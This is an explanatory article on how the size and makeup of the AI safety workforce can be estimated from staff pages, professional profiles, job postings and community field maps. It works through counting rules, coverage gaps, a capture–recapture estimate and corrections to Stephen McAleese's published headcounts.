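# Staff listings, professional profiles and field maps as evidence on who works in AI safety

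## What staff lists, profiles and field maps record

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. Technical researchers study the inner workings of AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that make them reliable. Policy work includes drafting standards, advising governments and campaigning. People work on AI safety at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at nonprofits, universities, start-ups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

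No census shows how many people work in AI safety, where they live, who employs them or what they studied. Governments do collect such figures for research in general. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, publishes counts of research staff by sector, region, education and field of research, but its fields are broad academic ones that don't include AI safety. Anyone who wants composition data on AI safety (data on how the workforce divides by attributes such as location, employer type and education) has to piece them together from what organizations and individuals put online for other reasons. A 2025 estimate that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers was built from such material. The material is patchy, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviewed what had been published on hiring and careers as of late April 2026, found that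 in many cases the only available sources were outdated or unreliable.

### Four kinds of public record

A team page lists an organization's staff on its own site. Someone in the organization writes it, usually to show applicants, funders and journalists who works there. The *Team* page of GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance and has an American parent and a British subsidiary, lists 90 names, made up of 60 staff, 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, and four board members. It gives each staff member's name and job title, but no start date or hours. Nine of the staff have titles in talent, hiring or people operations. Most of the affiliates and adjunct fellows have jobs elsewhere, four of them at Google DeepMind. Some organizations also publish a biography of each person. One biography at GovAI covers the person's earlier fellowship, research topics and degrees, and gives a job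 title one word longer than the one on the team page. University pages are even looser about whom they include. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists 73 names, including 39 graduate students and 18 affiliated faculty members, one of them a psychiatrist.

A professional profile, such as a LinkedIn page, is a public career record that people write about themselves, mostly for recruiters and colleagues, and update when they have some reason to. A full profile lists job titles, employers, dates, places and degrees, so it comes closer than any other source to the attributes in the opening question. It also lists skills in the member's own words. According to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy site, LinkedIn's taxonomists have sorted more than 41,000 distinct skills into 249 groups. Unlike a team page, which lists one employer's staff on a single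 day, a profile shows one person's career across employers.

Employers write job postings to attract applicants, and job boards collect them. Each record on AISafety.com's *Jobs* board gives a title, an organization, a skill set, a location, a minimum level of experience, a role type and a posting date. For example, the Center for AI Safety advertised for a full-time head of public engagement in the San Francisco Bay Area with at least ten years' experience. The board also lists a summer research programme in London, which is a training place rather than a job in the usual sense. Postings describe vacancies rather than people, and many vacancies never reach a board. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports 69 open roles at eight organizations on 17 June 2026, with the caution that this measures advertised openings and not what the field needs.

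A field map is a community-made directory or diagram of the organizations and projects in AI safety, meant to help newcomers. The best-known one began in 2023, and its makers rebuilt it after feedback from users (*Map of AI Safety v2*). Each entry has a name, a line or two of description and one or more of 16 categories, which range from governance and empirical research to newsletters and podcasts, but no staff numbers. A compiler can use a field map to find websites to visit, but many entries are for projects that employ nobody, or for spare-time blogs by people who already appear under another entry.

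### One institute, five counts

Nobody wrote these staff lists, profiles and field maps to count people, so whoever counts from them has to set the rules. An invented example shows how much the count depends on those rules. Suppose an institute's team page lists 12 people. Three are advisers with jobs elsewhere, and nine are employees. Four of the employees do no safety work: a bookkeeper, a recruiter, an office manager and an events organizer. The other five are safety researchers, two of whom work half time.

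| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Every name on the page | 12 |
| Employees, as headcount | 9 |
| Employees, as FTE | 8 |
| Employees who do safety work, as headcount | 5 |
| Employees who do safety work, as FTE | 4 |

Headcount is the number of people, whatever hours they work. One FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person's full-time work, so two people at half time make one FTE. All five results are correct, and the largest is three times the smallest. If the half-timers were the bookkeeper and the recruiter, the last row would be 5.

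Official statisticians define FTE more strictly than most people who count AI safety staff. Statistics Poland's *Full-time equivalents (FTE)* defines it as the hours a person actually spent on research during a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period, with a maximum of one FTE per person. A full-time employee who spends 75% of the year on research counts as 0.75 FTE, a half-time employee who spends half of that time on research counts as 0.25, and a full-time researcher who was there for only six months counts as 0.5. If one of the institute's three full-time researchers spends a quarter of her time raising money and another arrived on 1 July, the institute's safety work for the year falls from 4 FTE to 3.25, though the page still lists five researchers.

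National statisticians differ on whether to count people like the advisers. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for measuring research and development, separates internal personnel, whom the unit employs, from external personnel. Eurostat's definition includes external contributors who are fully integrated into the unit's research, but some countries leave them out of their headcounts, which Eurostat warns makes the figures harder to compare. The choice affects headcount far more than full-time equivalents (FTE). If the three advisers each give the institute a day a month, they add three people to the headcount but only 36 days a year, which is under 0.2 FTE on a working year of about 220 days. This is a good reason to prefer FTE, but the team page doesn't list hours, so an FTE figure from public sources always includes a guess about who works part time and on what.

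Support staff raise a similar problem. Under Eurostat's rules, the total includes managers, administrators and clerical staff who directly serve the research, but excludes canteen, maintenance, security and general administrative staff. The invented office manager could be included or excluded, depending on what the job involves day to day.

A compiler's most important decision is which research counts as safety research, because "AI safety" has no agreed boundary. Seven of the 39 graduate students at the Stanford Center for AI Safety work on lunar or satellite navigation. The maintainer of AI Watch, a public database of people and organizations, says on its *About* page that it has no firm criteria for inclusion. Every count therefore depends on its compiler's definition, and two compilers can disagree about the same person without either being wrong.

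### Stock and flow

The stock is the people employed on one date, and the flow is the people who join or leave over a period. Suppose the institute has nine employees on 1 January, three leave in June and three new people join in July. The stock is nine on both 1 January and 31 December, but the flow is three out and three in, and 12 different people worked there during the year. Someone who searches profiles for everyone with a job at the institute that year will find those 12 people, not the nine employed on either date. The team page also happens to list 12 names, so the two counts are easy to confuse.

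A team page shows the stock, meaning who works at an organisation at a given time. A profile can show both the stock and the flow of people joining and leaving, provided that people give start and end dates for their jobs. A job posting is evidence only of the inflow, and it doesn't show whether the new hire fills a new post or replaces someone who left. An institute that loses five people and advertises three posts looks from its postings alone as if it is growing.

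### Frame and coverage

The list from which people or organizations are counted is what survey statisticians call the frame, and anything not on it is left out of the count. If a compiler starts from a field map that omits the invented institute, the count will miss all 12 names, however carefully the compiler treats advisers and half-timers elsewhere.

Coverage is the share of the real population that a source contains. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* sets out the ways it can go wrong:

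- missing units that belong in the population;
- units that do not belong, including dead ones, such as an institute that has closed;
- duplicates;
- units in the wrong class, such as a government body that a compiler has marked as a nonprofit.

The advisers probably also appear on their main employers' pages, so a compiler who adds up pages without matching names would count them twice.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. If the institute also has three interns who do safety research but do not appear on its page, it has 12 people, nine employees and three interns. Simply counting every name on the page also gives 12, but a quarter of those counted are the wrong people. An average age or share with doctorates calculated from the page would include senior advisers in place of student interns. Statistics Canada recommends that statisticians report the components of coverage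 error as well as the net figure, which is more or less essential for composition data.

Few compilers of AI safety data publish the full list of organizations they considered. AIS Hiring Snapshot does so in its *Coverage roster*, which also shows whether each organization is in the current count. The eight organizations in the count have 69 open roles, the same total as on 17 June. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), has 24 of them, and the Center for AI Safety has 15. Because these two employers account for 57% of the openings, any finding about how senior or technical the openings are largely reflects those two. The roster lists Anthropic only as a comparison. Including it in the count could have changed the results considerably, which readers can see only because the roster is public.

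A compiler would ideally know how complete a source is before using it. *LinkedIn data* gives figures for a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force, except for India, whose figures carry a warning. This test is possible because governments measure the size of the labour force by other means. Nobody has an independent figure for the AI safety workforce, so nobody can say whether a given source covers 40% of it or 80%. Comparing sources with each other, as Statistics Canada also suggests, is a partial remedy. If a second list, made separately, includes many organizations missing from the first, the first is clearly incomplete. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence of completeness, since both compilers may have missed the same groups.

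Uneven coverage distorts data on a field's composition more than low coverage does. In a field with 100 people at nonprofits and 100 at companies, a source that lists half of each group gives the correct split. A source that lists 90 of the nonprofit staff and 45 of the company staff is more complete, with 135 people rather than 100, but it puts the nonprofits' share at 67% instead of 50%. Coverage of AI safety seems likely to be uneven in this way, because small nonprofits often list their whole staff on one page and large companies do not.

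### The steps from lists to composition data

In practice the inference runs through five steps:

1. List the organizations, usually starting from a field map.
2. Count the people at each one, with a rule for advisers, part-timers and support staff.
3. Find the safety staff inside the large AI companies, where they are a small part of the workforce and a team page is little help.
4. Assign each person a location, an employer type and an education, mostly from profiles and biographies.
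5. Date the result.

Errors in one step carry into later ones. If the compiler misses an organization in step 1, its people are missing from every later table, and a loose rule on advisers in step 2 produces too many professors in step 4. Compilers are most likely to skip step 5, because web pages seldom carry a useful date. The only date on GovAI's team page is the copyright year in the footer. Eurostat's research figures each refer to a stated calendar year, but they take longer to appear: Eurostat aims to publish preliminary figures 11 months after the year ends and final ones after 20. Someone working from team pages can have a number the same afternoon. For that number to be interpretable a year later, the compiler has to record the date and save a copy of each page, since the organization will keep editing the original.

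## Field maps as lists of organizations

Someone compiling a list of AI safety organizations will usually start with the AISafety.com map because it is free, searchable and maintained. Most of the problems with using it to count organizations or the people in them arise because it is meant as a guide for newcomers.

### How the AISafety.com map came about

The first version of the AISafety.world map went online in 2023. A community member who goes by plex started the project, and Nonlinear, a nonprofit that gives funding and career advice to people working on AI risk, paid for it through a bounty. The entries came from a public spreadsheet, and anyone could propose a change by commenting on it, filling in a form or posting in a chat channel. The announcement, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, also pointed readers to separate lists of training programmes, videos and local communities.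 When a commenter asked who would pay for the map in future, the announcement's author knew of no plans.

Bryce Robertson announced the second version in *Map of AI Safety v2* on 15 April 2025. Searchable cards below the drawing now show the same data, and projects that have shut down go to a "graveyard" instead of being removed. This helps anyone compiling a list of organizations, because a closed project that has been removed looks the same as one that was never added.

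Very few people maintain the map. According to *About us*, the site's page on its staff and funding, AISafety.com has 1.25 salaried employees, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. The same people maintain the site's lists of courses, events and funders. They plan to check the map for broken links every month and review all of it every three months. Otherwise they rely on readers to use the "Suggest listing" button, so an organization that nobody in this community has heard of can stay off the map for a long time.

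### What the 312 cards are

The 25 March 2026 version has 312 cards. Many cards have more than one category, so this table uses each card's first category.

| First category | Cards |
|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 |
| Empirical research | 34 |
| Funding | 33 |
| Governance | 31 |
| Research support | 25 |
| Conceptual research | 23 |
| Blog | 20 |
| Strategy | 19 |
| Advocacy | 16 |
| Resource | 15 |
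| Career support | 12 |
| Video | 12 |
| Capabilities research | 9 |
| Newsletter | 9 |
| Forecasting | 8 |
| Podcast | 6 |

Research and policy work, broadly defined (empirical, conceptual, capabilities, governance, strategy and forecasting), accounts for 124 cards, or 40%. Blogs, newsletters, podcasts and video channels account for 47. Some cards are for things that could not employ anyone, such as a set of flashcards for memorizing the map, an article on how funding in the field works, and other lists, including the AI Watch database.

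Many organizations also have several cards. AISafety.com has six, for its main site and its pages on media, advisors, funding, donations and self-study. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has four (a job board, an article, a podcast and a video channel), and the Future of Life Institute has three. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, has a card, and so does the research group he runs.

Even where one card stands for one organization, it gives no idea of size. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor describes several weeks spent trying to find every AI safety organization and estimate its headcount and spending. The client was MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The notes mention staff numbers for some organizations that are also on the map:

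| Organization on the map | Staff, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| China AI Safety & Development Association | none (a network of existing institutions) |
| Buddhism & AI Initiative | 4 |
| The Alliance for Secure AI Action | 9 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 34 |
| Safe Superintelligence | about 50 (an estimate) |

Each of the five has one card with a line or two of text. GovAI, whose team page has 90 names, has one card for itself and one for its fellowship. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, also has one card.

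A card has a name, a description, categories and a status, which separates active projects from closed ones. It has no field for location or staff size, though some descriptions mention one or the other. Google DeepMind is described as "London-based", Cavendish Labs as being in a small town in Vermont, and Simplex as a "small team". The descriptions of Anthropic and OpenAI give neither. Some descriptions indicate employer type with the word "nonprofit" or "for-profit", but most don't.

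### Rules for getting onto a list

*AI Safety World* gives the criteria for the original map. An entry must have reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as a goal, must have produced at least one output towards it, such as a research paper, and must still be active. New teams with a good record can get an exception. Individuals normally appear under their organization, though *AI Safety World* leaves open when a person deserves a separate entry. An organization that does almost nothing except run a training programme gets a single entry, but an organization with other notable activities can have two, which is why GovAI has two.

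The current map is looser than these criteria. DeepSeek and xAI both have cards, although *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* concluded that they "basically don't have safety teams". The card for Paul Christiano's blog describes it as no longer active. Ought, a research nonprofit, is still among the empirical research cards, but it moved most of its staff to a new company, Elicit, in September 2023. This matters little to a newcomer, who probably wants to know that DeepSeek exists, but a compiler can't assume that an organization on the map works on safety or still has employees.

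Other organizations work only partly on AI. The contractor's example is Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers that also covers biosecurity, climate and global health, and devotes perhaps 10–25% of its money and effort to AI risk. The map lists it under training and education. A yes-or-no list has to include all of Non-Trivial or none of it.

Compilers of other lists have used quite different rules. The *Interactive AI Governance Map*, again funded by Nonlinear, went online in March 2024. It drew on research by Damin Curtis and also took suggestions through a spreadsheet. A commenter soon pointed out that it would need a section for grassroots advocacy, such as the campaign group PauseAI. Categories affect coverage as well as layout, because nobody has a reason to look for protest groups if the map has no place for them. AISafety.com's map now has an advocacy category that includes PauseAI.

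*What is everyone doing in AI governance* divides nonprofits into major and less influential ones. Its author says there are no objective criteria for this and that the division rests on personal impression. The author also found it hard to tell whether the Center on Long-Term Risk did any governance work. The AISafety.com map lists the center under conceptual research, strategy and funding, so someone who filtered for governance would miss it.

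Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* records attributes that the AISafety.com map lacks. It has 117 entries in 16 countries, most of them with a country, a founding year and an employer type. But it has no named author, and its rule for inclusion is so loose that counts from it mean little. A note on the entry for a French healthcare AI company says it was included only because a user asked for it. At least 17 more entries, including think tanks founded in 1910 and 1916, have notes that their safety mission may still need to be verified. Redwood Research appears twice, and the second entry has a note that it is not a separate organization. A table of AI safety organizations by country made from this directory would contain errors that readers couldn't see from the table.

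ENAIS's *European Network for AI Safety* is a sign-up form for a directory of people who work on AI safety in Europe or would like to. People enter themselves, most fields are optional, and each person can choose to show their details only to the network's coordinators. ENAIS has also published a map of cities, with green markers for AI safety groups and blue ones for individual researchers and smaller groups. It describes the map as non-exhaustive and invites members to add what is missing.

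AI4Europe (2024) instead started from membership lists, surveying the members of nine EU-funded research networks, which together had 334 member organizations. By June 2024 it had 269 responses (80.5%). Some organizations belong to several networks, and without duplicates the total was 228. The compilers could state a response rate because they knew in advance whom they had asked. Makers of community maps have no membership list, so they can't tell which groups are missing. The rate varied a good deal between networks. All 32 members of AI4Media answered, compared with 14 of the 32 in ELIAS and 17 of the 27 in ELSA, the network for secure and safe AI. The survey covers AI research in general, so it is no substitute for a safety list.

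### Who gets left out

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) includes the table of organizations behind the estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers. The comments under it are probably the best public discussion of what such lists omit. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at UC Berkeley, objected that the table counts only people at AI safety organizations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety. The commenter argued that plenty of academics do safety research, some of them almost exclusively, at places that don't describe themselves in those terms. McAleese agreed that he had used the number of people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the number working on AI safety.

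University groups are the clearest gap in the AISafety.com map. McAleese's table of technical organizations has 20 active entries that are not on the map, 12 of them at universities. These 12 include the groups of Dawn Song, Sharon Li at Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang at Peking University, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose people page has 73 names. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley is on the map for his blog but not for his research group. A professor with eight doctoral students usually has a university web page but no logo or job adverts, and might never think to ask for a card on the map.

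Both lists include few Chinese institutions. The same commenter said that the table omitted many Chinese groups, including some with AI safety in their names. The AISafety.com map includes DeepSeek and two governance bodies linked to national institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, but Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise whose staff McAleese puts at eight, appears only as the publisher of a newsletter. The map also includes organizations from France, Argentina, the Philippines and elsewhere, and a Spanish-language site, so language alone doesn't explain the gap. It seems more likely that an organization is added once somebody in the English-speaking safety community knows about it.

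A third group of organizations uses another name for its work. The commenter's example was a "responsible AI" initiative at Carnegie Mellon University, one of several in the United States that might belong on the list, depending on the definition of AI safety. McAleese includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all of which the map omits. Leaving them out fits the map's original criteria, since their purpose isn't to reduce existential risk. Including them would also be a problem, because only some of the staff at a broad institute work on anything a safety compiler would count as AI safety. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is on both lists, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI.

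Another commenter named three policy organizations that McAleese had missed: Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. He replied that he had never come across them. The AISafety.com map includes all of them except Pour Demain. Each list has organizations that the other lacks, and the size of the overlap gives some indication of how many are missing from both.

### Estimating what both lists miss

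The overlap between two compilers' lists can be used to estimate how many organizations both missed. The larger the share of the first list that also appears on the second, the fewer organizations both are likely to have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

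The 34 cards with empirical research as their first category are a fair test, because McAleese's table of technical organizations covers similar ground. Its categories are different (interpretability, evaluations, LLM safety and so on), so the comparison needs a rule. Of the 69 rows in the table:

- 24 match one of the 34 cards;
- 20 are active organizations that aren't on the map at all;
- 23 are on the map under some other first category, such as Anthropic (capabilities research) and the Alignment Research Center (conceptual research);
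- 2 are the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which McAleese gives a year of closure.

The comparison excludes the 23 and the 2. McAleese also gives a closure year for the NYU Alignment Research Group, but the group still has one of the 34 cards, so it counts among the 24 matches. The 20 stay in, on the assumption that the map's makers would have put them under empirical research had they listed them. This leaves 44 rows to compare with the 34 cards.

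| | In McAleese's table | Not in the table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the map | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Not on the map | 20 | unknown | |
| Total | 44 | | |

The table contains 24 of the map's 34 organizations, so it seems to cover 24/34, or 71%, of the field. If 44 organizations are 71% of the field, the whole field has 44 ÷ 0.71, or about 62. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the overlap, the formula is

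N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 34 × 44 / 24 ≈ 62

The two lists together contain 54 different organizations, which implies that about eight more are on neither. By the same reasoning, the map covers 24/44, or 55%, of empirical safety research organizations.

The usual formula gives a standard error of about 4.6, so chance alone could move the estimate of 62 by about nine in either direction. Judgements about matching make little difference. The map lists the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Max Tegmark founded, and McAleese lists the Tegmark Group. Counting them as one organization raises the overlap to 25 and lowers N to 60. The estimate depends much more on which of the 20 unmatched rows belong. If only half of them do empirical research by the map's definition, n₂ falls to 34 and N to 48.

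The more serious problem is the formula's assumption that being on one list makes an organization no more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false here. Suppose a field has 100 organizations, 40 well known and 60 obscure. Two compilers work separately, and each finds 90% of the well-known ones and 10% of the obscure ones, so each lists 36 plus 6, or 42. About 33 organizations will be on both lists, nearly all of them well known. The formula then gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53, roughly half the true number. If each compiler had found a random 42 of the 100, only about 18 would have been on both lists, and the formula would have given about 100. Both compilers tend to find the well-known organizations, which increases the overlap, and because the formula divides by the overlap, its estimate of N is too low.

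The two compilers here weren't fully separate either. McAleese thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on AI safety organizations, and MATS belongs to the same community that sends suggestions to the map. He found other organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated research tool, and then visited their websites. Such searches turn up pages like the map.

One remedy is to estimate university groups and other organizations separately, since the map covers them so differently. Outside universities, the map and the table each have 30 organizations and share 22, which gives an estimated total of about 41. Among university groups, the map has 4, the table has 14, and they share 2, which gives 28. The sum is 69, compared with 62 from the undivided lists, so the bias runs in the expected direction. But the university estimate depends on only two matches, and one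 more would cut it from 28 to about 19, so 69 is no more reliable than 62.

Some errors raise N instead. McAleese compiled his table by September 2025, and the map's cards date from March 2026, so an organization founded in between could be on the map but not in the table. This makes the table look less complete than it was. Missing a match, for example because an organization has changed its name, has the same effect. These errors are probably smaller than the effect of fame, though nobody has measured either.

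No adjustment of the formula can account for organizations that had no chance of being on either list, such as a robustness group at a Chinese university whose members publish without using the word "safety", or a responsible AI centre that neither compiler would think to include. The 62 is an estimate of the number of organizations of the kind these two compilers were looking for. It is at best a minimum for the wider set of organizations whose staff do similar research under another name.

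## From a team page to a headcount

After listing the organizations, a compiler needs a staff number for each. Stephen McAleese has done this for the whole field twice. In 2022 he estimated about 300 FTE in technical AI safety research and about 100 in non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, which add up to the 1,100 mentioned earlier. He posted *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with a staff number for every organization, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which many people in the field read. Readers, including some who worked at the organizations concerned, questioned individual rows in the comments. His count is easier to check than most counts of AI safety staff, and checking it turns up a good many errors.

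### Where each staff number comes from

The 2025 post doesn't explain how McAleese chose the numbers, but he explained it when commenters asked. For each organization on his list, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn, the work it had produced and the people connected with that work. The final figure was "an intuitive guess" based on all of these. For non-technical organizations where only some people work on safety, he also guessed what share of them do.

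He had been more formal three years earlier. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he ranked his sources by reliability. Web pages listing an organization's researchers came first, followed by people who worked there, publications, and LinkedIn's staff figures. To use publications, he counted how many different people had written DeepMind's safety papers or posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He gave each estimate a 95% range and a confidence rating. For example, he estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley had 25 researchers, with a range of 5 to 50 and medium confidence.

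McAleese added up the ranges to get 99 to 558 technical researchers, around a total of 277. This makes the range too wide, because it assumes that every row is too high or every row is too low. If errors in different rows were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would be about 200 to 375. Some of the errors are surely related, since one person applied one idea of safety research to every row, so the right width is somewhere in between. The 2025 tables have no ranges or confidence ratings.

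What McAleese did by eye amounts to a multiplication for each organization:

FTE = N × s × h

N is the number of names on the team page, s is the share of them who work on safety, and h is the average fraction of a full-time week that those people spend on it. The invented institute has 12 names. Five of them do safety work, two of them half-time, so the result is 12 × 5/12 × 4/5 = 4 full-time equivalents.

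A team page gives N. It helps somewhat with s, because a job title usually separates a recruiter from a researcher, but a title like "research fellow" doesn't show whether the research is about safety. It gives no information about h. In 2022, McAleese proposed counting each part-timer at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as half a person. One commenter had heard that Epoch had about three FTE, another thought it had at least five, and McAleese settled on four.

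Leaving out h probably causes less error than guessing s badly. Most employees work full time, so if h is between 0.8 and 1, treating it as 1 inflates the result by at most a quarter. The share s can be anything from a small minority of the staff to all of them. McAleese entered GovAI at 40 FTE in 2025. Its team page, which has probably changed since he looked, has 90 names, so his figure implies that s × h is 0.44, or 0.67 if he started from the 60 staff. For the Stanford Center for AI Safety he entered 20, against 73 names, which implies 0.27. A reader could not work out either fraction from the team page alone.

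Most of the figures of five or more FTE in the technical table look like round guesses. Of these 43 figures, 33 are multiples of five, but only about one in five would be if they were exact counts. The figures for METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and for Goodfire (29) could well be counts of names.

### What insiders corrected

The 2025 table lists CHAI at 10. A CHAI researcher called this a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTE, adding that the group's website is an imperfect guide because not everyone on it works on AI safety. The table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25. An employee commenting on that figure thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to transformative AI, which would reduce the count to about six.

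| | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 | Insider, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 25 (at first 30) | 10 | 18 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 4 (at first 10) | 25 | about 6 |

In 2022 McAleese counted 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows on the Leverhulme centre's site, noted that many of them worked elsewhere, and chose 5 as a conservative figure. A commenter pointed out that the centre's relevant page listed only five people, that McAleese had already counted one of them at another Cambridge centre, and that another didn't seem focused on safety. He lowered the figure to 4. Three years later he entered 25, which looks close to the whole research staff, with s near 1. He told the employee that he might have overestimated and could reduce the number, but the table on LessWrong still has 25.

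The CHAI count is eight too low and the Leverhulme count about 19 too high, so correcting both would lower the grand total by only about 11, or 1%. The total therefore looks more reliable than it is. The errors are in different tables, so they don't cancel in the split between technical and non-technical work, which is what people usually want to know.

Other broad institutes probably have the same problem as Leverhulme. The Leverhulme employee expected so, and gave the Ada Lovelace Institute as an example. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is another likely case. In 2022 a commenter claimed to have it "on good word" that CSET had well under 10 safety-focused researchers. McAleese kept his estimate at 10, because he saw a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people, and more than 20 publications that year, about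 half of them on AI governance. His 2025 figure is 20. If only a quarter of the staff at Leverhulme, CSET, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute belonged in the count, their combined 75 FTE would drop to 19, and the non-technical total would fall by 11%.

Some rows may simply be too high. For example, the table gives the China AI Safety & Development Association 10 FTE, although the MATS contractor found that it had no staff of its own. The table also omits some organizations, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has 34 staff.

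### Totals that don't match the rows

The EA Forum copy of the post gives a total of 70 technical organizations and 645 FTE. Its table has 70 rows, but their FTE figures add up to 649. Apart Research, a nonprofit known for AI safety hackathons, appears twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate.

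On LessWrong he did remove the row with 10, and he also cut the other from 40 to 30. The remaining 69 rows add up to 629, the total given in the text. But the text still refers to 70 organizations, and the foot of the table still has the old totals of 70 organizations and 645 FTE. Three of the organizations have closed. Without them, the LessWrong copy has 604 active FTE and the EA Forum copy has 620.

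The non-technical table has 45 organizations and 489 FTE in both copies, and these rows do add up. The LessWrong text, however, gives 49 organizations and 500 FTE. McAleese had told commenters he would add organizations they named, so the four missing from the table are presumably ones they suggested.

This barely affects the headline, since 649 and 629 differ by 3%, far less than the uncertainty in any row, but anyone who copies the table into a spreadsheet will get a result that depends on which copy they used. The Apart Research figure is more suspect than the duplicate row. At 30 FTE, Apart has 5% of the technical total and the same staff number as Google DeepMind. McAleese's 2022 estimate for it was 4, with high confidence and a range of 3 to 6. Apart may have grown that much, but a page that lists volunteers or programme participants alongside staff would produce the same number.

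### How much of the increase is growth

Between the first count and the second, technical FTE rose from 277 to 604 and non-technical FTE from 86 to 489 (or 500 in the LessWrong text). Some of the increase comes from hiring and some from better searching. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 tables row by row roughly separates the two. The table below uses McAleese's founding dates and leaves out the three technical organizations that have closed.

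| Organizations in the 2025 tables | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the 2022 table | 223 | 166 |
| Founded by 2022 but not in that table | 143 | 128 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

About a quarter of the 2025 total, 271 of 1,093 FTE, is at organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's table. Two of them, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, were in the other 2022 table. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society account for 48 of the 128 non-technical FTE in this group. McAleese dates them to 2018, 2017 and 2014, so their 48 FTE are not growth since 2022.

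The 2022 technical table also had a row called "Other", with 80 independent researchers, doctoral students and participants in training programmes. McAleese found most of them by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum one at a time. The 2025 table has no such row, so the two technical totals cover different sets of people. Without the row, the 2022 total would have been 197. McAleese told a commenter that he might add one to the 2025 table.

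The organizations named in 2022 had 197 FTE then, and those still active have 223 now. That 13% increase over three years is implausibly small, given that several of them expanded quickly. CHAI's count fell from 25 to 10, probably because McAleese's judgement changed rather than because CHAI shrank. On the non-technical side, 12 organizations went from 76 to 166.

McAleese also fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve, in which the field grows by the same percentage each year, fitted the technical data best, with growth of 24% a year for organizations and 21% for FTE. For non-technical work, he reported that a straight line fits well and describes growth of about 30% a year. These claims conflict, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. A field that adds 30 people a year grows by 30% when it has 100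 people and by 6% when it has 500.

### Back-casting

To draw those curves, McAleese needed a staff number for every organization in every year, but he only had current ones. Estimating past values from present ones is called back-casting. In 2025 he used the simplest possible rule and gave each organization its current number in every year since it began. Google DeepMind has 30 FTE in the table and a founding year of 2010, so the data include 30 safety researchers there in its first year. That is 60% of the 2010 total of 50, and two other organizations make up the rest.

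Someone who was around in 2015 objected that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. The constant rule gives 56 for that year. McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

His 2022 post assumed instead that each organization grew in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size. Applied to the 2025 table, that rule gives 22 people for 2015, which fits the commenter's memory. But as McAleese noted, it fails for an organization that grows quickly and then levels off, and it can't represent one that has shrunk.

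The constant rule also distorts the growth rate. If organizations never change size, the field grows only when a new one appears, so the FTE curve is the curve of foundings weighted by present size. This explains why its 21% annual growth is so close to the 24% for organizations. Staff who joined established groups after 2022 are counted as if they had been there from the start, which makes the early years too high and the slope too shallow. Under this rule, the 2025 table implies 386 technical FTE in 2022 and growth of 16% a year since then. McAleese's own 2022 count was 277, and growth from 277 to 604 in 2025 is 30% a year.

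One LessWrong reader compared the 21% with growth of 30–40% a year among people working on AI capabilities, and concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly. Most of that gap disappears if we use the 30% estimate for safety. But 30% overstates hiring because it includes the organizations that McAleese missed in 2022, so we can't tell from these data whether safety is falling behind.

Another reader thought the curves flattened in 2025 and looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the year's count was incomplete. New organizations also take time to become known, so the last year or two of any such series tends to look flat even if the field is still growing.

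### Is the present count 50–100% too low?

A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up. His estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 post to more than 100 in the 2025 post. The commenter suggested that each year McAleese notices people who are new to him but have worked on safety for years, so his count for the current year is always too low and he later revises it upward. If past revisions are a guide, the commenter argued, the current figure is probably too low by 50–100%.

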